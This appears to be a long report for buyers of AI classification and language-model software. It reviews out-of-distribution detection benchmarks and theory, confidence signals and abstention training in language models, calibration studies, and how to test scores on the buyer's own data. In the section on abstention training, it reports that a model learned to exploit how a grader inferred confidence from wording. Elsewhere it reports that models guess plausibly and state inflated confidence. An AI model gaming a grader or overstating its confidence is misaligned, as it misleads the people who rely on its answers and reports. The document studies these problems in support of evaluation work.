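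*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on image classifiers under common rules. It used separate images for tuning and testing, and most of the smaller models were trained three times. For CIFAR-10, the "near" unfamiliar images show other kinds of object, and the "far" ones show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, datasets were sorted into near and far by how hard they were to detect as unfamiliar, so the gap in detection performance between the two groups is partly a result of the sorting.

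The AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one, whether or not the classifier labelled the familiar one correctly. Each cell gives near, then far:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
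| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.848 / 0.890 | not tested |

No method was best on every dataset. Among methods applied to an already trained ImageNet model, ASH, which alters the network's internal signals, did best, scoring 0.782 on near images and 0.957 on far ones. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.753 and 0.785. The more elaborate scores improved far detection more than near detection, and the plain softmax probability was hard to beat on near images.

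A detector with an AUROC of 0.76 can still flag unfamiliar inputs very poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with softmax confidence, energy and two similar scores. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the models on average also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims concerned drones, a detector like that would flag 495 ordinary claims and fewer than 40 of the drone claims.

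Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-spectrum test, which counts blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes as familiar. On ImageNet, the near AUROC of most methods fell by more than 0.10, and that of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The detectors were reacting to changes in appearance as well as to new classes. But the classifier labelled only 54% of this wider familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the original set, so many of the flags that the test counts as false alarms would have caught real mistakes.

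Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring detectors on the classifier's errors. They calculated the error rate among accepted outputs at every threshold and averaged the results. Their tests covered familiar images, damaged images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes, from sources including wildlife cameras and tissue slides. None of the published alternatives beat the softmax baselines across this range.

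Whether the Mahalanobis distance beats softmax confidence depends on the test. With a large pretrained classifier and CIFAR-100, its average error rate on entirely new classes from another photo collection was 0.222, against 0.255 for softmax confidence. On new varieties of known classes, its error rate was 0.158, against 0.070. A vendor who reported only the new-class test would make the Mahalanobis distance look better, but a buyer whose inputs mostly change in smaller ways would accept more errors by using it.

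They also found that rounding can damage the softmax score. The same type of classifier is so confident on CIFAR-10 that, at the usual 32-bit precision, many of its probabilities round to exactly 1 and can't be ranked against each other. The AUROC for separating right from wrong outputs was 0.859 at 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit. A vendor that rounds probabilities to two decimals would lose much more of the ranking.

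### Does training on sample outliers help?

Outlier exposure has some of the best averages on these benchmarks, but much of its success depends on which outliers the developer picked. On CIFAR-100, its average near-OOD AUROC in the OpenOOD comparison was 0.883. This kind of average can combine very different results. *AOE* (2026) lists outlier exposure's scores as 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.767 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, although they came from different classes.

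In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that a detector fitted to examples of unfamiliar images mostly learned to recognise the particular datasets they came from. They fitted a simple linear detector to the features of familiar images and of images from one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on other images from that same unfamiliar dataset. The AUROC was 0.989 for ImageNet models and 0.945 for CIFAR-100 models. When they fitted the detector to several unfamiliar datasets and tested it on one it had never seen, the AUROC fell to 0.917 and 0.747. A score that used no unfamiliar examples reached 0.891 and 0.808, so on CIFAR-100 the fitting made detection worse. Choosing a single number on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results.

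Training on sample outliers can still help a lot when the familiar data is narrow. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish five apple leaf conditions. Its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.482 on photographs of cars and 0.415 on flowers, so it tended to be more confident about flowers than about leaves. Switching to the energy score barely changed this. Shah then retrained the model with 1,600 unrelated pictures, none of them of cars or flowers, pushing energy down for leaves and up for the other pictures. The AUROC rose to 0.938 on cars and 0.952 on flowers, while accuracy on leaves fell slightly, from 0.934 to 0.923.

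A "not a leaf" class did even better, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 on both. Almost anything may be easy to tell apart from close-up photographs of apple leaves. None of the test sets contained leaves of another crop, which a farmer would be more likely to photograph by mistake. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The new class caught bottles and cans but often missed hamsters and mice.

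Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate when familiar things look different. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images was over 10% lower. For the insurer, this could mean catching more drones but misrouting more phone photographs.

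### Can one detector work for every kind of unfamiliar input?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that detection is not learnable without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest possible for its type of rule as familiar training examples are added, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be.

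A detector trained only on familiar inputs cannot always make the right choice when unfamiliar inputs can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose an insurer's training data contains no claims involving drones, and that 10% of ordinary claims and 30% of drone claims say only "damaged garden shed". If drone claims make up 1% of all claims, accepting the shed claims causes errors on 0.3% of the total and flagging them causes errors on 9.9%, so the detector should accept them. If drone claims make up half of the total, accepting the shed claims causes errors on 15% and flagging them on 5%, so the detector should flag them. Because the training data is the same in both cases, the detector will treat the shed claims the same way in both, and in one case that will cause more errors than the alternative.

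*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results even for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because the training examples don't show where the familiar region ends. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Scanned forms meet that condition, since a page has a finite number of pixels and shades. But learnability only means that detection succeeds as the number of examples grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee success for an insurer with a few thousand claims.

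Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the theoretical limits on detection are less severe under assumptions that real data may satisfy. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance *τ* from every familiar one. Then a detector that accepts inputs within *τ* of a training example and rejects all others will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, then for any target error, a fixed number of examples is enough. This rule is close to the nearest-neighbour score, so the result suggests why distance methods do well on inputs far from the familiar ones.

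The insurer can't use past claims to check the assumption, because they don't reveal how close future drone claims will be to ordinary ones. A drone claim on the usual household form could easily be closer to ordinary claims than some ordinary claims are to each other. Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthen part of the original result by proving that a lack of overlap alone is not enough, even if the detector can use any rule. Both papers leave room for detectors that work on specified kinds of unfamiliar input, but no method can guarantee that it will flag all unfamiliar input, even if a vendor promises this.

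### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Fang and colleagues ask what a detector could learn from familiar data. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only the differences that separate its own classes, even when the data would let it learn more. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

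Softmax confidence and energy also respond to uncertainty about the label, which is different from unfamiliarity. A claim for a suitcase stolen from a parked car could belong to motor, household or travel, so the software may give an ordinary claim low confidence. It may also assign an unfamiliar claim, such as one for a drone, to household with high confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could have several labels. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

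They then tested how much a better distance could help. For each of several ImageNet models, they trained a linear classifier directly on familiar and unfamiliar features, which no real detector could do in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar datasets from the familiar data. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in the features raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Lee and Kang later reported results consistent with this.

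Obvious fixes include larger models, ensembles and models of the data itself. Larger networks trained on more pictures learn more useful features. But even the largest network Li and colleagues tested, trained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5% on unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. They attribute this error to the network learning features that don't distinguish the two groups.

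Ensembles flag an input as unfamiliar when their networks disagree about it. Training on more familiar data leaves less uncertainty about the networks' settings, so they tend to agree more, even though there are just as many unfamiliar inputs. Another, seemingly more direct method estimates how probable each input is under the familiar data, but that estimate doesn't show how probable the input is under another source. In experiments, a more accurate model of the familiar data was sometimes a worse detector.

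The argument is convincing for new classes that resemble old ones, but less convincing on two other points. The error described as irreducible comes from a linear classifier on one model's features, so a detector that draws curved boundaries, or a different model, might do better. Scores can also be useful without measuring unfamiliarity, and several reached an AUROC above 0.9 on far images in the OpenOOD comparison. If the insurer wants to catch errors, uncertainty about the label is close to what it needs, and it makes sense to flag the stolen suitcase claim. This is consistent with the strong results for softmax confidence in Jaeger and colleagues' tests. The objection applies mainly to vendors who present low confidence as a sign that an input is unlike the training data.

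### Unfamiliar text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, but Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. They set thresholds on the uncertainty scores to accept 95% of familiar pairs, then tested pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. The thresholds accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and 92% of the QNLI pairs, so the scores were almost useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its pairs may often have been correct. Tests of this kind also need to report the model's accuracy on the accepted pairs.

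These detectors are harder to apply to models that write text, because such models have no fixed list of classes. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained to summarise news and then receives a recipe. Its method combines information from the text's individual tokens instead of relying on a classifier's output, and it improved detection in summarisation and translation. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites experiments with the LLaMA family of language models in which further training on the familiar data improved detection. Both approaches suit a model with one narrow job. A buyer can hardly say which texts are unfamiliar to a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet.

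In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapt scores designed to detect unfamiliar images so that they detect wrong answers from language models. The scores can be adapted because a language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which makes each step a classification with a very large number of classes. They report strong accuracy at detecting wrong answers in reasoning tasks, using a single answer and no extra training. This is evidence that the scores can catch errors, but not that they can recognise unfamiliar text, because a model can make a reasoning mistake on a familiar kind of problem.

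## How do language models signal uncertainty, and how often are the signals right?

The insurer's classifier can divide a probability of 1 among four teams, but a language model writes free text and has no fixed list of possible answers. Suppose the insurer also gives its clerks a language model for policy questions. A clerk asks what excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) applies to a burst pipe, and the model replies "€250". The clerk could use any of five signals to decide whether to check that answer. The signals differ in what they cost, whether the vendor makes them available, and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

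### Five signals and what they cost

Token probabilities are the signal most like a classifier's confidence score. The model gives each token a probability as it writes, and the product of an answer's token probabilities is the chance that the model would write exactly those words. When the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, this product works much like a classifier's score. In free text, it also depends on phrasing. If the model gives "€250" a probability of 0.50 and "250 euros" a probability of 0.40, the top answer scores only 0.50, although the two answers give the same amount and have a combined probability of 0.90.

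The model calculates token probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But they are a weaker sign of whether an answer is right when the model reasons at length first. If it has already concluded in its reasoning that the excess is €250, the next few tokens will almost certainly repeat that figure, and their probability will be close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

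A buyer can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But they caution that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's tendency to follow instructions, not just its uncertainty.

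Another method is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trace to earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If group *g* contains a share *q*ᵍ of the answers, the entropy is

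$$H=-\sum_g q_g\ln q_g$$

Suppose ten samples contain "€250" four times, "250 euros" twice, "The excess is €250" once, "€500" twice and "no excess" once. Seven of the ten give the same amount, so the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give 1.47, which overstates the disagreement. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and the answers have to be grouped by meaning, usually by another language model. Terven and colleagues note that this kind of check misses consistent mistakes. For example, the entropy would also be 0 if the model misread the same clause in the same way in all ten samples.

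The model can also judge its own answer. In a method called P(True), the software shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses a softmax to convert the raw scores of the tokens "True" and "False" into probabilities. The probability of "True" is the confidence score.

Finally, a developer can train the model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The buyer then gets a flag at no extra cost, but usually has no threshold to adjust.

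| Signal | What the buyer needs | Added cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Almost none |
| Stated percentage | Only a suitable prompt | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Random sampling, and a way to group answers by meaning | Several times the original cost |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more short call |
| Trained abstention | A model whose developer trained it to decline | None |

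### What the newest models' interfaces return

The strongest commercial models often don't provide token probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says that settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on medical questions and had to use the confidence percentages the model stated, because token probabilities weren't available through the interface. According to OpenAI's list of limitations for GPT-6 Astra, developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. So even if Astra returned the probabilities of its answer tokens, they would come after its reasoning.

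In July 2025, Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, including the top alternatives to each chosen token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later posts on Google's developer forum report that the feature is missing or has stopped working. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models don't return token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message that calls the feature unsupported, for requests that had worked until that day. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that a developer moving to Google's newer Interactions interface found no setting for the feature. These are users' reports about particular models, and none concerns Gemini 4.

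Anthropic's interface did not return token probabilities for Claude in 2025, so a buyer should assume they are unavailable unless the current documentation lists them. With all three companies, a buyer can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, repeat the question or count refusals. A buyer whose review process relies on token probabilities could suddenly lose access to them.

### Why training encourages guessing

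A language model without a good answer often produces a plausible one instead of declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarises a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues that explains why. Some errors start with the training text. For example, a person's birthday may appear there only once, and nothing else there helps to predict it. A model that has learned to produce typical text will still supply a date, because sentences about birthdays usually contain one.

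Later training and testing then reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) lists four widely used tests that work this way. On MMLU, which has four options per question, even a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. Ravikumar points out that a test can encourage guessing in two ways. Some developers train on a test's questions, as with the school mathematics set GSM8K, and this teaches guessing directly. Even without such training, developers may use test scores to choose which models to release.

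A different rule charges for mistakes. Suppose that answering should pay only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t*. Terven and colleagues use these scores:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-t & \text{right answer}\\ -t & \text{wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{no answer}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 − *t* points, a wrong one loses *t*, and declining earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t* on average, so answering scores better than declining only when *p* is greater than *t*. Dividing all the scores by 1 − *t* gives the version that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, about 5.7 points at 0.85 and 19 points at 0.95. Under this rule, blind guessing no longer improves a model's average score, but the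 model needs a usable estimate of *p* to follow the rule well.

### What happened when developers trained on such rules

Terven and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on the rule with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They compared this with leaving the model alone and filtering its answers. One filter used P(True), recalibrated on 500 labelled answers. Another, the "selector", was a scorer that they trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict which ones were right. They tested everything on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, the source of all the training data, and on 500 from a different source, NQ-Open. The results below average two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, and the trained model is the best of four variants:

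| | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among accepted | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Model trained on the rule | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Training on the rule greatly reduced errors, mainly because the model declined to answer much more often. But the trained model hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by only about two percentage points, and the share changed by about the same amount for a control model whose training reward ignored the requested threshold. The differences between training variants were too inconsistent across three runs to show that any variant was better.

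A possible explanation is that training compares each response with the other responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and the comparison doesn't change. The threshold only makes a difference when the model declines to answer in some of the responses.

The filters show that a model's judgment of its own answers can be useful. On TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.779 and the selector had 0.852. The original P(True) scores were poor as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.314. Recalibration improved this to 0.189 without changing the ranking. The automatic grading was too strict, as it had marked 40 of 150 checked responses wrong when they were right in meaning. Correcting these barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

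On NQ-Open, every method made so many mistakes that never answering would have scored higher under the rule. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787. The thresholds failed because the researchers had calibrated the scores on TriviaQA, where the model was right more often.

Reflection, a commercial developer, reports clearer success with a simpler rule. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with a threshold of 0.5 and half a point added to every score. The model rarely declined at first, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reward. Reflection therefore fine-tuned it on examples in which about two thirds of the responses were refusals, then picked training questions that produced a mixture of outcomes. As training progressed,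 confident errors became less common, while accuracy stayed roughly stable on questions the model could already answer.

Before this training, longer reasoning made the model less likely to abstain. At high reasoning effort, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. After the training, that fell to 12%. Reflection also tried a finer scale that gave separate credit for hedged answers, but dropped it because the model learned to exploit how the grader inferred confidence from wording.

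An "I don't know" trained in this way is a real flag, but the threshold for answering is low. The reward favors giving any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, so the insurer could not assume that 95% of the answers it gets are right.

Developers can reward accurate percentages too. One such reward is *a* − (*c* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this reward can improve calibration without improving the flags. Before training, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already samples, so training could seldom reward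 low percentages. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy first teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence scores. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Models that started from this stage had better calibration and ranking under all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

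### How close are stated percentages to the truth?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. Confidence and accuracy were still strongly correlated.

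The gap depended on difficulty, with percentages often too low on easy questions and far too high on hard ones. One of the six sets shows this especially clearly because official life tables give the true probabilities. The model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which that person died, and states the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the average true chance was 9.6%. Reasoning models did much better on this set, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. A buyer who checks stated percentages only on routine questions could miss that they are far too high on difficult ones.

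ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 more recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Fifty were spatial puzzles, 50 required exact arithmetic, 50 asked for particular words from well-known books, and 50 concerned things that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. A blind guess with a stated confidence of 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 on average.

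Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning effort and 0.141 at low effort. Five of the 15 models did worse than the blind guess. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by a wide margin, with 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did better. Nearly all the percentages it gave were around 25 or between 80 and 100.

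The study treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy, so part of the gap between models comes from how many questions they got right. The best models' confidence percentages are still informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had assigned 82.7% confidence to every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. It scored 0.103 (lower is better), which was only possible because it tended to give right answers higher percentages than wrong ones.

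In both studies the model rates an answer it gives at the same time. Forecasting success on a long task before starting it seems to be much harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then forecast its chance on each one and spent about three weeks trying to resolve them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or were defectively stated. The average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine (10.3%).

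| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

The model solved 9 of the 87 open problems, but the forecasts of whether it would solve each one were very inaccurate as probabilities. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. They still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 0.75 and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with the problems that had the highest forecasts.

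The design probably makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on a random set of problems. The list contained only problems the model rated at 50% or more, and choosing the highest of many imprecise forecasts tends to select overestimates. The ranking is also less certain than a three-decimal figure suggests, because it depends on nine successes, several of which shared a proof method.

### Why an accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

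Abstention needs its own measures, and the best-known one is easy to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, with the help of an automated question writer. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. If a model gets *r* questions right, *s* partly right and *w* wrong, and declines *d*, then

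$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{r-w}{r+s+w+d}\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{w}{s+w+d}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give a right one, which is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Errors among accepted |
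|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that seldom declines | 900 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 9% |
| Model that often declines | 300 | 70 | 630 | 10% | 19% |

The first model has a much higher hallucination rate than the second, but a clerk who reads one of its answers is less likely to be misled. The rate still matters to the insurer because it reflects whether the model declines questions it can't get right, though it has to be read alongside accuracy and coverage.

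When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, each answering 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

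These figures are enough to work out how differently two of the leaders behave. With 68% right and a net score of 46, Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. The same kind of calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59% right and 5% wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Right, among answers graded right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
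| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | about 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | about 93% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also far more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how serious a mistake is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.85, where each wrong answer loses about 5.7 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score well above zero and Fable 5.1 well below. At 0.95, both would do worse than a model that never answered.

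A very low hallucination rate can also mean that a model answers fewer questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the list, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three. It can't have got more than about half of the questions right, or its net score would have been higher. Current models differ so much that a general statement about whether language models recognise the limits of their knowledge is of little use to a buyer choosing one.

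These questions also have short factual answers, and the models had to answer them without documents or search. A clerk's question about a policy is different, because the answer should be in the document the insurer supplies.

### What happens when no answer is right

Other tests make questions unanswerable and count how often the model declines to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". All five models they tested chose that option less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o chose it on 38.2% of the questions, GPT-5 on 19.2%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 23.8%.

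GPT-5 declined only half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave fewer wrong answers with high stated confidence. It gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of the altered questions, against 42.8% for GPT-4o, so a buyer who flagged everything at 0.8 or below would have accepted fewer bad answers from GPT-5. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.809 on the original questions to 0.691 on the altered ones. On the original questions, its stated confidence was also close to its accuracy, with 82.8% of its answers right and an ECE of 0.040.

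Token probabilities revealed some problems that the models' stated confidence did not. LLaMA-3, another small open model, stated an average confidence of 0.970 on the altered questions, but the average probability of its chosen letter was 0.280, close to the 0.25 of an even split among four options. GPT-4o's stated confidence (0.863) and token probability (0.883) were nearly the same, so the probabilities would not have helped.

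The test may underestimate the models somewhat. A question with its correct option missing still contains all the information needed to answer it, so "none of these" would be more accurate than "insufficient information". A model that picks the closest remaining option may be reacting to that wording. The researchers also added warnings that details might be missing, without changing the questions, and counted it as a failure that the models' confidence hardly changed. That seems harsh, because the warnings didn't make the questions harder. The five models tested are also no longer current.

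The way a question is presented can also affect whether a model declines to answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether the price of an asset would rise over the next days or weeks, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, and 54.0% of the time when it came with a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Panels of invented numbers had about the same effect as real ones.

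The stated probabilities hardly moved, and most forecasts stayed near 50%. If Aggarwal had counted only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel would have been 7.5%. So the percentages still indicated doubt when the models had stopped declining to forecast, and a buyer who counted only refusals as flags would have missed it. In Aggarwal's further tests on other subjects, some models never gave a forecast and others always did, with no clear link to capability.

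The models did much better when Aggarwal had them first classify whether a question could be answered. They labelled 90% of the unpredictable questions as unpredictable, and then gave a forecast on only 0.4% of those.

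## How can a buyer test confidence scores on their own data?

Almost all the results above come from other people's data, and software that did well there may do badly on the insurer's claims. To find out, the insurer has to run the software on claims whose right team it already knows, and count the errors.

Before collecting any data, the insurer should write down the statement it is testing, with numbers, so that the results could refute it. An example is "at a threshold of 0.90, the software accepts at least half of all claims and sends at least 95% of those to the right team". "The software knows when it is unsure" is too vague for any test to refute. The insurer should also decide in advance what counts as an error, what a review and an error cost (€8 and €100 in the earlier example), which subgroups it will look at, and which model version and wording of the options it will test. Someone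 who makes these choices after seeing the results can nearly always find a threshold or a subgroup that looks good.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The insurer should draw the sample at random from the claims it really receives. As long as the source stays the same, this makes the test claims exchangeable with later ones, and every guarantee below depends on that. Claims chosen because they were interesting don't qualify, and neither does a demonstration set from the vendor. The sampling period also matters. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank where complaints jump from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. A sample from a quiet month would miss that jump.

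The vendor must not have seen the claims. If it used them to train the model or fit a temperature, the software will look better on them than on new ones. The test also sends the inputs to the vendor's computers, so the insurer should draw a new sample for the next test unless the contract bars the vendor from using the old one.

If one burst water main leads to ten claims, software that misreads one of them will probably misread the others, so the ten claims provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. For typed decisions that share a template, *ThinkJev* (2026) uses the number of distinct groups as the sample size and scales the error count down to match. The insurer could do the same, or draw only one claim per event.

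The people who label the sample should not see the software's answer or score, because someone who reads "household, 0.97" will tend to agree with it. They should also read each claim afresh instead of taking its label from the insurer's records, which can contain the software's mistakes. For example, if the software sent a travel claim to the household team and a clerk there paid it, the records now list it as a household claim.

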